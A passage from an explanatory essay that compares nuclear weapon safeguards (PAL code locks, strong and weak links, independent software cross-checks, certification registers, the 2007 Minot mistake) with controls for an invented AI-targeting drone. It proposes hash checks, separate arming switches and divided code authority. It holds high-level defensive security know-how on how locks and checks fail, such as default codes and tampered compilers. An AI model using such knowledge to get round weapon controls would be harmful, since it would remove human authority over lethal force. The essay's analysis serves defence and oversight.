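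In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Taken literally, that statement doesn't contradict Blair, because the locks could have been set to eight zeros for years without anyone using the code. No public document seems to establish whether they were.

If Blair was right, the lock was genuine and correctly installed, but its owners had defeated it by the way they configured it. The manufacturers in the PKfail case did much the same when they shipped devices with a sample key. An inspector of the invented drones should therefore try a few obvious codes and factory defaults, as well as hash the software that checks them.

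### Strong links, weak links and the unique signal

Unlike PALs, which guard against unauthorized use, strong and weak links guard against accidents such as crashes and fires. In US weapons designed since the 1970s, a barrier surrounds the parts that can set off the explosive. Electrical power can cross it only through strong links, sturdy switches that stay open under heat and shock.

One strong link closes only when it receives the unique signal, typically a fixed sequence of 24 pulses of two kinds. There are about 16.8 million such sequences, and one wrong pulse locks the switch. Another strong link closes only when sensors detect the motion of a real delivery.

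The weak links are parts inside the barrier that the weapon needs to detonate and that fail early in a fire. If a weak link fails at 200°C and the strong links hold until 600°C, for example, a growing fire will make the weapon permanently inert long before the barrier gives way.

The unique signal protects against electrical noise and damaged wiring. It doesn't have to be secret, so it would not stop a saboteur who knew the sequence and could reach the wires. The US Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) therefore prohibits source code and configuration files from containing the signal in a directly usable form. It also requires that software assemble the signal only after an operator acts, not guess at the missing parts of a damaged signal, and overwrite the signal after sending it.

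This idea would strengthen the invented drone considerably. Its consent rule is a line in a configuration file, so anyone who replaces the file removes the rule. A separate arming switch could instead stay open until it receives a message from the operator's control unit. With altered weights or settings, the drone could still misidentify a target, but it couldn't fire without that message. The control unit would have to sign a new message for each strike, because malicious software could replay an old one.

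### Independent checks of nuclear software

The Air Force manual is a closer precedent for the drones than any lock, because it deals with proving what software a weapon contains. It applies mainly to software that can affect a "critical signal", one that authorises, arms, launches, releases or makes safe a nuclear weapon. Its definition of software includes configuration files, scripts, data files and the designs loaded into programmable chips, much as a good manifest would. The Air Force Safety Center decides how deeply reviewers must examine each part.

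| Review | Typical software | Who does it | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis | Creates, alters or validates a critical signal, or shares memory with software that does | A separate organisation | Errors, unintended actions and deliberate sabotage |
| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation | Carries targeting data, supplies navigation or tests components | A separate organisation | Failure to meet the safety requirements |
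| Regression testing | Other software that connects to the critical parts | Usually the developer | Side effects of a change |

For a cross-check, the reviewers must be independent of the developer in management, money and technical work. They can't belong to the same company as the developer, and if both are government bodies, they can't share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. The developer can't hire a former reviewer onto the same programme for three years or one release cycle, whichever is longer.

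The reviewers get compilers and other tools from the original makers, write their own tests, and keep their methods secret from the developer. Even when they report a fault, they shouldn't reveal which test found it. They report apparent sabotage directly to the Safety Center. At the end they should rebuild the program from source and compare it bit for bit with the version the developer delivered.

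The developer must also buy its compilers without revealing what they are for, so that nobody can prepare a tampered copy for a nuclear programme. This makes it harder to target a weapon with Ken Thompson's attack, in which a tampered compiler inserts a backdoor into the software it compiles. It wouldn't help if an attacker had tampered with every copy of the compiler.

Some of the smaller rules would be easy to copy. The manual requires software to store critical commands and states as patterns that two flipped bits can't turn into another valid value. If the invented drone stores "consent required" as 0 and "not required" as 1, a single flipped bit removes the consent requirement. If it uses 10110010 and 01011100 instead, which differ in six places, two flips produce an invalid value. The manual also requires two distinct human actions before launch or release, but only one to cancel.

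Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that the Air Force has since gathered more than 80 specialists to rewrite the manual, so details may change.

### Loading software and target data

Nuclear software may run only after the system has loaded and verified every instruction and start-up file. The system must treat a load as failed until it receives positive confirmation, and must show the crew the result.

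The US Air Force manual also covers the transfer of files to the weapon. Files on a rewritable drive need encryption, a signature or a hash that reveals tampering. On a write-once disc, the developer must record everything in one session and close the disc. A program other than the one that wrote the disc must then compare every bit with the original.

Target data get similar protection inside the aircraft or missile, but aircraft mission-planning software needs no nuclear safety certification, on the reasoning that the operator expresses human intent by entering the data. That works if the operator knows what the coordinates should be. If malware in the planning program has changed them, the operator could enter the wrong target without realizing it.

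### The list of certified items

Crews also need to know which equipment they may use. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, last amended March 2026) makes the Master Nuclear Certification List the sole authority on whether a system, piece of support equipment, program or facility is certified. An item marked "Design" has passed its technical reviews but isn't cleared for nuclear operations until it is marked "Nuclear". The list can also restrict a single damaged or modified item by serial number.

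Managers normally update the list on the last working day of each month, and units must review the changes at least monthly. Once a year, units must survey their certified support equipment, with some exceptions, and confirm that the plates and markings match the list. A program manager who wants to modify a certified item must first assess whether the change would affect its certification.

An air force could run the drones' register in much the same way, with two changes. A plate is enough to identify a bomb trolley, but the drones' software has to be identified by hashes. The register also has to reach everyone who relies on it. NATO host nations can't open the American list, so they work from a spreadsheet extract, which could lack an urgent restriction until someone sends a new copy.

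### Minot, 2007

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with twelve cruise missiles. Six of the missiles had nuclear warheads by mistake.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. Staff at Minot decided to send a different set of six missiles and updated the movement plan, but not the worksheets that crews used. The crews therefore collected the original set, which still had its warheads, and four groups that should have noticed did not.

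| Group | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Crew opening the store | Did not properly verify the missiles, a job that should take about 45 minutes |
| Convoy crew | Began connecting the trailer while the first check was under way |
| Aircraft crew chief | Accepted the missiles without the required verification |
| Flight crew | Inspected only the six missiles without warheads |

The last detail comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment of Classified Missile* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012) records that the bomber then sat unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours, until a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

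The shortcuts had built up over years. Minot had once used placards and orange cones to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. Bomber units had stopped signing for weapons by serial number at each handover. Some crew members did not think "verify" meant a physical check. Spencer and colleagues add that someone had removed a safety check from the loading checklist during the previous decade. Inspectors missed these changes, partly because a readiness inspection might involve only one aircraft.

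The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) called nuclear surety "sound, but needs strengthening". The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed, found a serious erosion of focus, expertise and discipline. The task force's finding fits the evidence better, because four groups in a row failed to do a check they were all ordered to do.

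If four independent checks each miss an error one time in ten, all four will miss it one time in 10,000. The checks at Minot were far from independent, because every crew expected missiles without warheads and could assume that somebody else had looked. Five bodies that sign a drone release can fail in the same way if each relies on the others to hash the files.

The drone's hash comparison should run automatically before every launch, because people get bored with repeated checks. The Defense Science Board recommended storing missiles with warheads separately from those without. Test drones with experimental weights should likewise be kept in a different hangar from armed drones that look identical.

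### Where the comparison breaks down

The first difference is the number of items. The US stockpile holds about 3,700 warheads. If two people spent 45 minutes a year on each drone, 1,000 drones would take 1,500 working hours, but 200,000 drones would take 300,000 hours, the work of about 150 full-time staff. For cheap drones, automatic checks and random inspections have to replace most two-person handling.

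Military AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapon software. The Air Force manual forbids updating nuclear critical software by continuous delivery, in which developers send out frequent updates after mostly automated tests. Developers may update other software on the same weapon this way if it can't send data or commands to the critical software. The invented drone's radio software could meet that condition, but its targeting model could not, because the model exists to influence what the weapon does. A separate arming switch under the operator's control would reduce the danger of a bad update, though the operator might still approve an attack based on a false identification.

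Custody also differs. Nuclear weapons are kept under guard most of the time, in zones that nobody may enter alone, and a US Air Force instruction requires both members of each two-person team to be certified as reliable. Drones travel in trucks and crates, and the enemy captures some of them. Drone units could still easily copy one personnel rule. The Pentagon bars people with access to "Sigma 14" information, which covers ways to defeat a nuclear weapon's controls, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Likewise, engineers who know how to bypass the drones' start-up checks shouldn't service the drones.

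The hardest difference to overcome is in testing. The manual expects reviewers to read all the source code, including machine-generated code, and recommends tests that run every statement. Those tests reveal little about a neural network. Every picture goes through the same arithmetic, so one picture can run almost every statement in the invented detector without showing which other pictures the model will get wrong. But an air force can fly its drones against realistic targets every week, which nobody can do with nuclear weapons.

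Nuclear forces will face this problem too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* predicts that AI will enter early-warning sensors and decision aids first, and lists false model outputs and excessive trust in automation among the hazards. Such tools could influence a president's order without carrying any critical signal, so the manual's strictest reviews might not cover them.

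### What to copy

| Practice | Use for the drones | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding by a separate organisation | Copy for all ordinary software | Retraining the weights costs far more |
| Load treated as failed until confirmed | Copy | A broken sensor or missing file grounds a drone |
| Single register with restrictions by serial number | Copy, with hashes | Cut-off units need a recent signed copy |
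| Signed handover by serial number | Copy for storage and depots | Slow at the front |
| Two people for every task | Use for signing keys, calibration and depot work | Doubles the labour |
| Code from higher command before arming | Use selectively | A jammed unit can't fight |
| Line-by-line review | Use for ordinary programs | Doesn't work for weights |

The code lock, or PAL, needs the most care as a model because it authorises use but does not verify content. It would unlock a weapon with altered software, provided that the lock still worked and the crew had the code. A hash check would pass a drone running approved software even if a mutinous crew was about to launch it. The drones need both protections, and the mission server already combines them by withholding its key until the drone passes attestation.

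PALs are also designed on the assumption that the person at the top is entitled to give the order. The Department of Defense instruction makes the president the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons, and the locks keep everyone below him from acting alone. If a head of government held the arming codes for all 1,000 drones, he could lock the units that opposed him and unlock the ones that supported him. For weapons that a plotter could use inside the country, the power to issue codes should be divided, like the power to sign releases, and commanders should keep the ability to refuse orders.
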